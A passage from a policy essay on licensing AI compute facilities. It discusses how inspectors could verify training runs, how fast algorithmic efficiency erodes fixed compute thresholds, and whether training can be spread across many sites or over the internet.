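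Under this scheme, the operator has to reveal very little, mostly information it already has. But the regulator could not learn what data went into a model, which model a customer was running, or whether the customer had carried out a required safety test, because the operator doesn't look at customers' code. "Confidential computing" might eventually help. Some chips, including the H100, can run code in a sealed area and produce a signed statement about what ran there, without revealing the code or data. As of 2024, no one had fully validated this for checking training runs.

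SpaceXAI and Meta train models in their own data centers, so they would keep records on themselves. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that supply their own computing, but a licensing agency would probably also want its own meters at those sites.

Meters on the building's power supply are easy to install, and their readings are hard to dispute. Ansari rates them as ready for rough estimates of how much computing a cluster does, but by themselves they can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Counters inside the chip could be far more precise. The H100 already has some that track operations, but Nvidia built them for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's firmware (its built-in software) can tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to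 become common enough.

### Recomputing part of a training run

Another approach is to make the developer prove what it did. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check training runs without giving inspectors the model or the data. It has four main steps:

1. From time to time, firmware on each chip saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. A large model is spread over many chips, so each snapshot contains only a slice of it.
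2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights.
3. An inspector picks chips at random and asks the developer which transcript explains each snapshot. The developer answers with hashes, short codes that identify a file without revealing its contents.
4. The inspector and the developer together rerun parts of the training from the transcript and check that the result matches the snapshot.

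A snapshot that fits none of the transcripts would be evidence of a hidden run. If every snapshot fits a transcript, the transcripts can show how much computation the developer used in total, what kind of data it used, and how much of the training was reinforcement learning. The inspector could also test the finished model's abilities.

The inspector doesn't need to examine every chip. If each chip in a hidden run has saved at least one snapshot of it, then:

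chance of finding the run = 1 − (1 − share of chips in the run)^(number of chips inspected)

In a cluster of 100,000 H100s, a hidden training run on 5,000 of them for 90 days could use about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than half the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. An inspector who checked 60 chips at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 5,000. If the hidden run used only 1,000 chips, the inspector would need to check about 300 to have the same chance of finding one.

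Rerunning a small sample of the training is also feasible. One thousandth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run is 10²³ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could perform in about three days at 40% of top speed. Deciding whether the results match is harder. Chips can add the same numbers in a different order each time, and the rounding differences grow over many steps. The inspector therefore has to tolerate some mismatch, and a cheating developer might hide something within that tolerance.

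A developer might also invent an innocent-looking transcript that leads to the same weights. Shavit builds on proof-of-learning, which uses records of training to show where a model came from, but says the scheme needs a new version of the technique. For reinforcement learning, the transcript would presumably have to include all the generated attempts and enough information to check that the model produced them.

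Shavit presents this as a high-level design with open problems. By 2023 manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of them without the security features the design needs. It also can't prevent small training runs, and it depends on an accurate list of everyone's chips, since a developer could train on chips the inspector didn't know about.

Still, the snapshots bear directly on the main question for a training license, which is whether the chips are training a model. If the weights in a chip's snapshots keep changing in small steps, the chip is probably training a model, and if they stay the same for weeks, it is probably serving one. Chips that only generate attempts for reinforcement learning would fall in between, with weights that stay the same for a while and then all change at once. A facility license could require operators to save snapshots and transcripts,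 but first someone would have to build the system and let skilled attackers try to fool it.

### Six layers of checks

Rival governments may not trust one another's chips or firmware, so relying on a single verification method would be risky. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper by Baker and colleagues, therefore proposes combining six layers of verification. One uses security features built into the AI chips, and two use external devices attached to the chips. The other three rely on people, for example through programs that protect and reward whistleblowers.

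The outside devices could include network taps, which copy the data passing between servers. An inspector could then rerun a sample of the work and compare the results with the copied traffic, much as in Shavit's scheme but without relying on the chip to save its own snapshots. Analog sensors would measure physical signals such as power use, to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing done. The paper also considers how to reproduce a model's inference exactly, which would help with the rounding problem, and how to check non-AI work in the same data center.

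If each of the six layers missed half of all violations, and their failures were independent, only one violation in 64 would get past all six. In practice, some failures would be connected. For example, no device at the declared sites would detect a secret data center, and only people who knew about it could report it.

This scheme requires more of the operator than the other schemes do. The operator would have to let outsiders attach equipment to a network that carries its model weights, store sensitive data long enough for inspectors to sample it, and allow its employees to speak to inspectors. Each extra device would add to the security risk, as would the inspectors themselves.

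Many of the parts of an inspection system exist separately. Engineers routinely copy network traffic and measure power, and companies in other industries are used to whistleblower laws. But Baker and colleagues acknowledge that some of the technology has yet to be built or tested against serious attack. MIRI's draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips until better technical checks were ready.

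A national regulator has an easier job than a treaty inspector because it can order a company to hand over records and punish false statements. It could therefore start with weaker technical checks. This relies on the company fearing punishment more than it wants the model, which is probably true of most companies most of the time. The checks work less well against a government. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor and control inference in *Beyond Training*. Fifteen use technology already in commercial service, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs its own models.

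### Weighing uranium and counting operations

Shavit compares the problem to uranium enrichment, since the same centrifuges can make fuel for reactors or material for bombs. International inspectors deal with this partly by keeping accounts, as a bank does. For each period, they calculate:

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Nuclear inspectors can check an operator's figures by weighing containers and analyzing samples. Their measurements never match the records exactly, because scales have errors and some material sticks to pipes, but a gap larger than the expected error needs an explanation. Analyzing a uranium sample also reveals how enriched it is, whatever the operator has recorded.

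An inspector could keep similar accounts for a cluster by subtracting the operations the operator declared from those the chips could have performed. The gap would be large even if the operator declared everything, because chips spend much of their time waiting. At top speed, 100,000 H100s could perform 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If the operator declared 40% of that but achieved 55%, the undeclared 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations would be enough for a training run above the threshold in President Biden's order. Good measurements of power and chip activity would narrow the gap, though nobody has shown by how much at a site this large.

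An inspector can't work out how much computation went into training a model from its weights file alone. The file shows how many weights the model has, but the total also depends on how many tokens the developer trained it on, which the file doesn't show. Testing the model's abilities would give a rough idea of the total at best.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari argues that monitoring equipment for AI chips should meet the standard of nuclear inspections, where tampering leaves visible signs, such as a broken seal on a container. The equipment doesn't need to be impossible to defeat. A broken seal doesn't prove that any uranium is missing, but inspectors can open the container and measure again. At a data center, deleting the logs may leave inspectors with nothing to measure, because the chips hold no other trace of last month's operations. So a license would have to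 make missing logs a serious violation in themselves.

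## How quickly do better algorithms shrink the cluster that must be licensed?

Even if inspectors could count every operation in a training run, a fixed compute threshold would cover less each year, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation. These gains in algorithmic efficiency come from better training data as well as better algorithms. If efficiency triples in a year, a developer can match last year's model with a third of the operations, and so with a third of the chips running for the same time.

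Published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves range from about 1.6 times to 60 times a year. If the rate is slow, an agency can choose a threshold and leave it alone for years, but if it is fast, the threshold could be out of date before the agency has licensed the first sites.

### Measuring the rate

One way to measure algorithmic progress is to choose a benchmark score, find the model that reached it with the least training computation at each date, and calculate how fast that amount fell. This can give absurd results when there are few models to compare. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, and it performed about as well with a fifth of the training computation. As Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out, a fivefold gain every month would compound to about 244 million-fold in a year (5¹²).

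*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) applied this method to models released between 2023 and 2025, using their average scores on ten benchmarks. The median gain across score levels was 16× a year, and a weighted average was about 60×. Scher also compared two models from the Chinese Qwen family, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one did better with about a tenth of the computation.

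Readers objected that developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, and that these figures leave out the computation newer models use to reason for longer before they answer. Scher accepted the first point as a limitation, but thinks the extra computation for reasoning is mostly too small to matter for catastrophic risks.

Another method is to fit an equation to many models at once. The best-known earlier estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and measured how well they predicted text from Wikipedia and the older Penn Treebank collection. The computation needed for a given result halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain in efficiency each year. The study covers only pre-training, and it assumes that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given time,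 which is certainly untrue.

For a newer estimate, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability and placed 179 models on it. Their equation is:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with more computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb ÷ k). With the central values, 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, the factor is about six.

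The weak point is k, which could be estimated from only 12 of Meta's Llama models. The Llama 2 models alone imply a gain of four times a year, while the Llama 3.1 models imply 20 times a year.

### Gains that need a large cluster

Researchers can also train old and new kinds of model side by side. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined typical public training recipes with typical public datasets from 2019 to 2025. They found that efficiency grew only 1.57-fold a year over those six years. Their runs used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of the reporting threshold in President Biden's order. The study also left out synthetic data and everything developers do after pre-training.

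Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the gains in algorithmic efficiency since 2012. The innovations they tested on small models improved efficiency less than tenfold in total. Adding published estimates for other innovations, such as better data, brought the total to less than a hundredfold, whereas Ho and colleagues' 2024 study had implied a 22,000-fold gain.

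Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. After 2017, developers moved from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which underlies today's language models. In the experiments, the Transformer needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's computation to reach a modest level of performance, but only 1/29 to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 10²² FLOP, about the size of a notable training run in 2023. At that scale, they estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Most of it came from the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data.

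This is a very long extrapolation, since the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP. But if it is right, small clusters have gained much less than large ones. A hundredfold improvement over 11 years is only about 1.5 times a year, close to the rate Patel and Han measured. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms improve a model only if the developer has enough computation to use them.

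| Source | Evidence | Gain per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 models, 2012–2023; pre-training only | 3× | 95% interval of about 1.8–5.3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 179 models, 38 benchmarks; mostly pre-training | 6× | 1–50×, depending on the model family |
| Scher | Models from 2023–2025, ten benchmarks | 16–60× | Overall guess of 20×, 80% interval 2–200× |
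| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments on innovations from 2012–2023, extrapolated | 2.1× | Sensitive to the extrapolation |
| Patel and Han | Small experiments on recipes and data from 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65×, from measurement error alone |
| Epoch AI | Judgment from published estimates; all stages of training | 10× | 80% interval of 2–50× |

A licensing agency would want to know how quickly the computation needed to reach a known, dangerous capability falls, whatever methods developers use. The small experiments probably give too low a rate, because they leave out much of modern training. Scher's figures probably give too high a rate, because they include training aimed at the benchmarks. Dario Amodei, who can see Anthropic's private figures, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. A reasonable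 agency might plan for threefold annual gains but check that its rules would still work with tenfold ones.

Running a model is becoming more efficient too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that the inference computation needed for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions falls by a factor of about 3.2 a year, not counting better hardware. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of a given benchmark score has fallen faster, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, because of competition and better chips. So the number of chips needed to use a dangerous model is shrinking along with the number needed to train one.

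### A 10²⁶ FLOP run, three years later

Take a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP that has to finish in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. If each H100 has a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and achieves 40% of it:

chips = 10²⁶ ÷ (7.8 × 10⁶ × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 32,000

These inputs are realistic, since Meta's chips ran at about this speed while training Llama 3.1 405B. Each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and Epoch AI's 14% allowance for other computing equipment. The cluster therefore needs about 45 MW of IT power, more than twice the moratorium bill's 20 MW design trigger.

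If efficiency triples every year, the same performance will take 1/27 as much computation after three years, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. About 1,200 H100s could do that in 90 days, using less than 2 MW. The cluster would already have dropped below 20 MW after nine months. Other rates give very different results:

| Gain per year | H100s needed after three years | IT power after three years | Time until the run needs under 20 MW | Time until 16 H100s are enough |
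|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 8,300 | 12 MW | 22 months | 17 years |
| 2.1× | 3,500 | 4.9 MW | 13 months | 10 years |
| 3× | 1,200 | 1.7 MW | 9 months | 7 years |
| 10× | 32 | 45 kW | 4 months | 3.3 years |
| 20× | 4 | 6 kW | 3 months | 2.5 years |

The last column uses the limit for unmonitored clusters in MIRI's draft treaty. The bottom row is hard to believe, which is a good reason to doubt that a rate measured over two years can continue for another three at every scale. But even at the slowest rate, the run drops below 20 MW in less than two years.

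The details of the calculation matter less than the rate. The bill's limit probably includes cooling, and if that added 20% to the load, the threefold case would take 11 months instead of nine. Newer chips would shorten the time, since at Colossus 2's ratio of computing power to IT power, the original run would need only about 27 MW today.

A developer willing to wait could stay below a limit on site size without better algorithms, since a 20 MW cluster of H100s could finish the original run in about 200 days.

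Physics sets a minimum amount of fuel for a nuclear reactor, but nobody knows of a similar minimum for the computing power needed to train an AI model. A chain reaction sustains itself only if each fission causes at least one more on average, and with too little fuel, too many neutrons escape for that to happen. Engineers can reduce the amount by using more highly enriched fuel or reflecting neutrons back into the core, but the properties of uranium set a limit that no design can get below. The legal definition of a reactor can therefore stay the same for decades.

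Uranium enrichment is a closer match. Gas centrifuges use only a few percent of the electricity that the older gaseous diffusion plants needed, which makes a plant easier to hide. But this was one large change over several decades rather than a threefold gain every year.

### Followers catch up while leaders move on

Better efficiency helps large developers as well as small ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper hardware and better algorithms. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget produces a better model.

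After three years in the threefold example, the access effect lets a company with 1,200 H100s match the original model. The performance effect lets the original developer, still using 32,000 H100s, train a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP with the old methods.

The leading developers also keep adding chips. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, the largest runs would use 125 times as much computation in three years, before counting any gain in efficiency.

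Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the largest developers to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and smaller developers to reach them later. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found evidence of both in the results of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on a single benchmark of exam-style questions. At the frontier, training computation explained 80% to 90% of performance. The best model at the end of the period took almost 5,000 times as much computation to train as the best one at the start, while the efficiency gains that developers shared were only 7.5-fold.

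Efficiency mattered much more below the frontier. The least computation any major developer used to reach a low fixed score fell 50-fold, or almost 8,000-fold if small developers are included. This is good evidence that a license for the largest clusters would cover the best models but would soon stop covering models as capable as last year's.

It is less clear whether the followers' models would eventually be as useful. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose spending on computation stays constant with one whose spending grows exponentially. It proves that the gap eventually closes on any measure with a ceiling, such as a test scored out of 100%, because both developers end up near the top. On a measure with no ceiling, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, the gap normally remains. It closes only if the measure grows more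 slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation, which itself hardly grows.

By one rough calculation, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training computation. If a leader's model makes a mistake in one step out of 2,000 and a follower's in one out of 1,000, few people would notice the difference on a short task. But on a task of 1,000 steps that a single mistake would ruin, the leader's model would succeed 61% of the time and the follower's 37%. A license covering only the largest clusters would therefore work better against dangers that come from long, difficult projects than against dangers that need only a good enough model.

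### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a large model and trains a smaller one to give the same answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 40% fewer weights and about 3% of the training computation, according to Epoch AI.

If that ratio held for the 10²⁶ FLOP model, which is far from certain, the smaller version would take about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One round of distillation would then match slightly more than three years of threefold annual gains. Fine-tuning an existing model usually takes even less computation, which Ansari puts at less than 1% of that used in pre-training.

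Part of the saving appears only because the total for the smaller model leaves out the computation that went into the larger one. Ho and colleagues therefore excluded distilled models from their 2025 estimate. Scher includes them, arguing that developers will normally use existing models to help train new ones. Scher's choice makes more sense for setting a threshold, because an agency trying to identify clusters that could produce a dangerous model should assume that their owners will use any help available.

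Supporters of facility licensing can reply that somebody has to train the larger model first, probably at a licensed site. Distillation helps a smaller model approach the larger one's abilities but doesn't by itself take it past them. A license could also require developers to watch for customers who collect answers in bulk. Developers can already refuse access to people they don't trust, and Scher mentions a report that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude.

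These measures would slow distillation more than prevent it. A customer can spread its questions over many accounts, and a developer can't tell from a single question whether the customer will read the answer or train on it. If the larger model's weights are public, people can generate the answers themselves without going through the developer.

### Lowering the threshold

The obvious response is to lower the threshold as efficiency improves:

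new threshold = old threshold ÷ (gain per year)^(years)

If algorithms improve threefold a year, a 20 MW threshold would have to fall to about 0.74 MW after three years, enough to power about 530 H100s. If they improve tenfold a year, it would have to fall to 20 kW, about the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Like the treaty's inspectors, the agency would then be responsible for university departments and small companies, many of which would have bought their chips lawfully without expecting to need a license.

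The agency would also have to find out the current rate. It could train test models each year with the best published methods, but it wouldn't know about methods that companies kept secret. Mertens and colleagues found that, among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. A threshold low enough to catch the most efficient developer would also cover many harmless projects by less efficient developers.

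A fixed number in a statute would be worse, because only the legislature could change it. Ansari cites Hooker's argument that hard-coded thresholds are shortsighted because the relationship between computation and risk changes so quickly. Lawmakers could let the agency adjust the number within limits, perhaps with a year's notice, but companies would find it harder to plan a building because they wouldn't know whether it would need a license when it opened.

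Lowering the threshold can also stop working. Barnett writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that regulation based on computing power would probably become infeasible if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip.

### Licensing only the frontier

An agency could instead raise the threshold as the largest clusters grow and accept that older capabilities will spread. This would keep the number of licensed sites manageable and leave small developers alone. Pilz and colleagues think that overseeing the largest users of computing power can address the most severe risks, at least for a time, if those risks come from the most capable models and their large-scale use.

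The drawback is that a model could leave the licensing system without becoming any safer. If a model trained in 2026 could help someone make a biological weapon, an equally capable one trained in 2029 on 1,200 chips could give the same help. Better models elsewhere wouldn't change that unless someone had used them to make the weapon harder to build or its effects easier to treat.

Some dangerous models may never need a large cluster. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. One H100 running at 40% of its top speed could perform that many operations in three days. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar specialized tools might help someone design a pathogen, and a facility license would not cover them at any practical threshold.

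### Using the delay

Pilz and colleagues propose using the time between a leading developer's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to everyone else. Large developers would test their models thoroughly and tell the government what they found. They could then use the same models to build defenses, for instance by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models could exploit them.

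If efficiency is the only thing that changes, the length of the delay is:

years = ln(leader's computing power ÷ follower's) ÷ ln(gain per year)

A developer with a 20 MW cluster would take 3.6 years to match what a similar 1,000 MW cluster can train today if efficiency tripled every year, and 1.7 years if it improved tenfold every year. The delay may be shorter in practice. Fogelson and colleagues note that smaller, cheaper models with public weights have often matched expensive private ones in less than a year. Many of these smaller models' developers have far more than 20 MW, and some probably use distillation.

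A year is long enough to fix a lot of software, but often not to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine. Pilz and colleagues also doubt that a better model would always help the defender, since even a very good protein predictor might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one had helped design. Defenders can start work only once somebody notices the danger, so poor testing could use up most of the delay, and publishing the weights would end it immediately. Governments would have to pay for defenses against threats that might never appear, and trust a few large companies with the most capable models in the meantime.

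### Restricting the research

MIRI's draft treaty would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some such restrictions to hold back AI for more than a few months. In Barnett's view, progress in algorithms is almost impossible to reverse, whereas a government can at least try to find missing chips.

Enforcement might involve tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Barnett thinks it helps that few people can advance the frontier, because a government would struggle to recruit many of them into a secret program without anyone noticing. But researchers could move to countries that refused to cooperate, and governments might not let foreign inspectors into classified projects. If AI systems do more of the research, officials will learn less from interviewing people.

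Deciding which research to restrict would also be hard. In Patel and Han's experiments, better data improved efficiency 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, while better model recipes improved it only 3.7-fold. A ban on new algorithms would not affect the larger source of progress, but one on improving data could affect anyone who sorts and cleans large collections of text, including people with no interest in training a frontier model.

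These restrictions would limit scientific freedom much more than a facility license would. They would also prevent improvements that make harmless AI cheaper and reduce its electricity use. Barnett would prefer to target only research that increases general capabilities, but a method that halves the computation needed to train a medical model may well do the same for a general one.

Limits on computing power could slow research on better algorithms even if scientists could publish freely. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some improvements look unimpressive in small training runs, so researchers without large clusters might never discover them. But researchers who lost access to large clusters would have a strong reason to look for methods that work well on small ones.

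## Can one training run be spread over many sites?

Several leading developers have already spread single training runs across multiple data centers. This looks like a serious objection to facility licensing, because each license applies to a particular site. How serious it is depends on who owns the sites and how many a run needs.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, separate two arrangements that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organization coordinates a single run across data centers that are some distance apart. In decentralized training, many independent contributors supply chips over the internet, with no central organization coordinating them. Both rely on the same technical advances, but they leave a regulator in very different positions. A company that links two campuses is still one company with two enormous sites, whereas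 a run shared by dozens of volunteers may not have a building worth inspecting. (Epoch AI calls both arrangements "decentralized".)

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

When a developer splits a run between two campuses, each campus normally keeps a full copy of the model and works on half of each batch of text. Like the chips inside one cluster, the campuses must combine their corrections at every step before either can continue, which keeps the two copies identical. Engineers call this data parallelism. Suppose the model has a trillion weights and each correction takes up two bytes:

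data per exchange = 10¹² weights × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes = 16 trillion bits

A link that carries one terabit (a trillion bits) per second would need 16 seconds to exchange one set of corrections between campuses. If each step takes only 10 seconds of computing and the campuses exchange corrections after every step, the chips will spend more time waiting than computing. If the campuses exchange corrections only once every 100 steps, the 16-second wait comes after 1,000 seconds of computing and hardly matters.

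| Exchange | Link speed | Computing between exchanges | Time per exchange | Length of a run with 90 days of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 1 terabit per second | 10 seconds | 16 seconds | 234 days |
| Every step | 32 terabits per second | 10 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 94.5 days |
| Every 100 steps | 1 terabit per second | 1,000 seconds | 16 seconds | 91 days |
| Every 100 steps | 0.1 terabits per second | 1,000 seconds | 160 seconds | 104 days |

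The table assumes that the chips stop computing during each exchange. If they kept computing, the exchanges in the first row would still delay training, because 16 seconds of traffic can't fit into a 10-second step.

The distance between sites matters much less than the capacity of the link connecting them. A signal in optical fiber travels 1,000 km in about five milliseconds, but getting 16 trillion bits into the cable takes much longer.

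A developer can buy a faster link. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) advertises a system that connects data centers 83 km apart at 136 terabits per second. At that speed the two-terabyte exchange would take 0.12 seconds, or twice that if the figure is the total for both directions. The capacity is the vendor's own figure, but it suggests that nearby campuses can already exchange corrections at every step.

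The developer could also use bigger batches, which would mean fewer steps and fewer exchanges. But beyond a certain size, adding more text to a batch improves the correction very little.

### The DiLoCo family

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. It then compares its current weights with the ones it had at the last exchange, and the sites average the differences:

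average change = sum of (weights at the last exchange − weights now) over all sites ÷ number of sites

The sites treat this average as one large correction and apply it with momentum, so the direction of earlier corrections partly carries over into the new one. They then all start again from the same weights. Momentum gives a much better model than simply averaging the copies.

With 100 steps between exchanges, DiLoCo needs a hundredth of the traffic. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the researchers used up to 500 steps with only a small loss of performance. The loss grows with the number of sites because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training computation, based on results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training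 Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025). If the pattern continued, a run over 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as an ordinary one.

DiLoCo still sends everything at once, so the sites need a fast link that is idle most of the time. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different times while training continues. In the two-campus example, this would turn a 16-second burst at one terabit per second into a steady 16 gigabits per second. Streaming DiLoCo also shortens each number to four bits, which would cut the traffic to four gigabits per second, less than the ten that a good business internet connection can carry.

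Every site still had to keep pace with the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets each site train at its own speed and send fragments to a central program, the "syncer", which runs on ordinary processors. The syncer waits briefly for whichever sites are ready, combines their fragments, giving more weight to sites that have processed more text, and sends back the result. A site that breaks down misses some updates and catches up when it returns.

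Douillard, Rush and colleagues mainly wanted to cope with chip failures. They simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, so one fails about every 26 seconds. When the cluster was divided into eight groups, it spent 88% of its time on useful work. With ordinary training it spent 58%, even using software that drops failed chips and carries on. Both methods produced models that scored about the same on tests.

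Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four U.S. regions over links of only two to five gigabits per second. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that this was more than 20 times as fast as ordinary synchronization. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary training.

These tests are good evidence that the method works, but the models were small. Douillard, Rush and colleagues compared it directly with ordinary training on models of up to nine billion weights, less than a hundredth of the size in the two-campus example. They found that the method's performance relative to ordinary training improved as models grew. The largest developers are in the best position to know whether that continues for models 100 times larger.

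### Campuses that already work together

Google did its first multi-site training runs without DiLoCo. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centers, though the number of sites and the distances are unclear. Kryś and colleagues report that Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were also trained across multiple sites. For Gemini 2.5, Google split each batch among nearby data center buildings. In a May 2025 test, Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights in two data centers 1,000 km apart.

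Microsoft has built the best-known permanent link between sites. In November 2025 it announced that it had connected its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta. The campuses are roughly 700 miles and five states apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*, and the fiber between them is reserved for AI work. In *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, published by Microsoft, a company manager describes "a network of sites supporting that one job".

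Two sites joined by a fast link aren't necessarily working on the same training run. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), the network also lets the company assign different kinds of work, such as fine-tuning and generating data, to whichever site has room. An inspector in Atlanta who saw heavy traffic from Wisconsin would have to ask what it was for.

Electricity is the main reason to spread a training run over many sites. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that clusters of more than 100,000 chips are outgrowing single data centers, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to join sites in different regions.

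### Ten gigawatts over 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* is the most detailed study of how far a single training run could be spread out. It describes a hypothetical 10 GW run across 23 data centers in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. A 4,800 km ring of fiber connects them.

In about 100 days, the sites could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times as much as the run for xAI's Grok 4, which was the largest at the time. Epoch AI assumes a model with 72 trillion weights and ordinary training, in which the sites exchange data after every step. Each step involves about 1.1 billion tokens and takes nearly five seconds. Each exchange can take at most a quarter of a second if it is to add no more than 5% to the length of the run.

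A signal would take 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. Sending the corrections in the remaining time would require links of six petabits (6,000 terabits) per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. These links would still be a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI puts the fiber and switches at $410 million, while the buildings would cost about $90 billion and the servers $150 billion.

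So a company that can afford 23 data centers can also afford to connect them, and it doesn't need DiLoCo. At the same prices, laying fiber over the distance between the Fairwater campuses would cost less than $70 million. The Atlanta campus alone probably cost about $24 billion, if Epoch AI's average cost per gigawatt applies to it.

Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to prefer a single campus where they can get one. Every link is one more thing that can fail, software for many sites is harder to write, and each site needs its own permits and skilled workers. A future training method might also need faster communication than any long-distance link can provide. But requests for a grid connection of 200 MW or more take over 55 months, and utilities are wary of committing several gigawatts to one customer. Epoch AI guesses that runs above 10 GW will be spread over sites of a few hundred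 megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

A licensing agency could handle this fairly easily. The smallest of the 23 sites would have 300 MW, 15 times the moratorium bill's threshold, and would be visible by satellite. The agency would just need more staff to inspect 23 sites instead of one.

### Training over the internet

Decentralized training would be much harder to license, since its contributors may have only a server or two each. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes the largest example, a model with 72.7 billion weights trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Training it took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, by the usual rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token.

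Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join the run without asking permission. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. In each round, they trained separately for 20 minutes (30 steps) and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results over ordinary internet connections, so their chips were computing 94.5% of the time. They kept the exchanges short by sending only the largest 1/64 of their changes to the model, rounded to two bits each. Each participant saved what it left out and added it to later rounds.

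A blockchain, the kind of shared public ledger used for cryptocurrencies, recorded who took part and rewarded them. To stop people from collecting rewards for useless or copied work, a program called a validator tested whether contributions improved the model and chose which to include.

Covenant-72B performed respectably, but only at about the level of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on a widely used test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2, and did somewhat worse on several other tests. It had trained on about half as much text. Lidin and colleagues note that the comparison isn't fully controlled, because the models also learned from different data.

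| Training run | Where | FLOP | Compared with Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 6 × 10²² | 1/8 |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | One cluster | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 80 times |
| Grok 4 | xAI's own chips | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,000 times |
| Epoch AI's example | 23 linked sites (imaginary) | 5 × 10²⁸ | 100,000 times |

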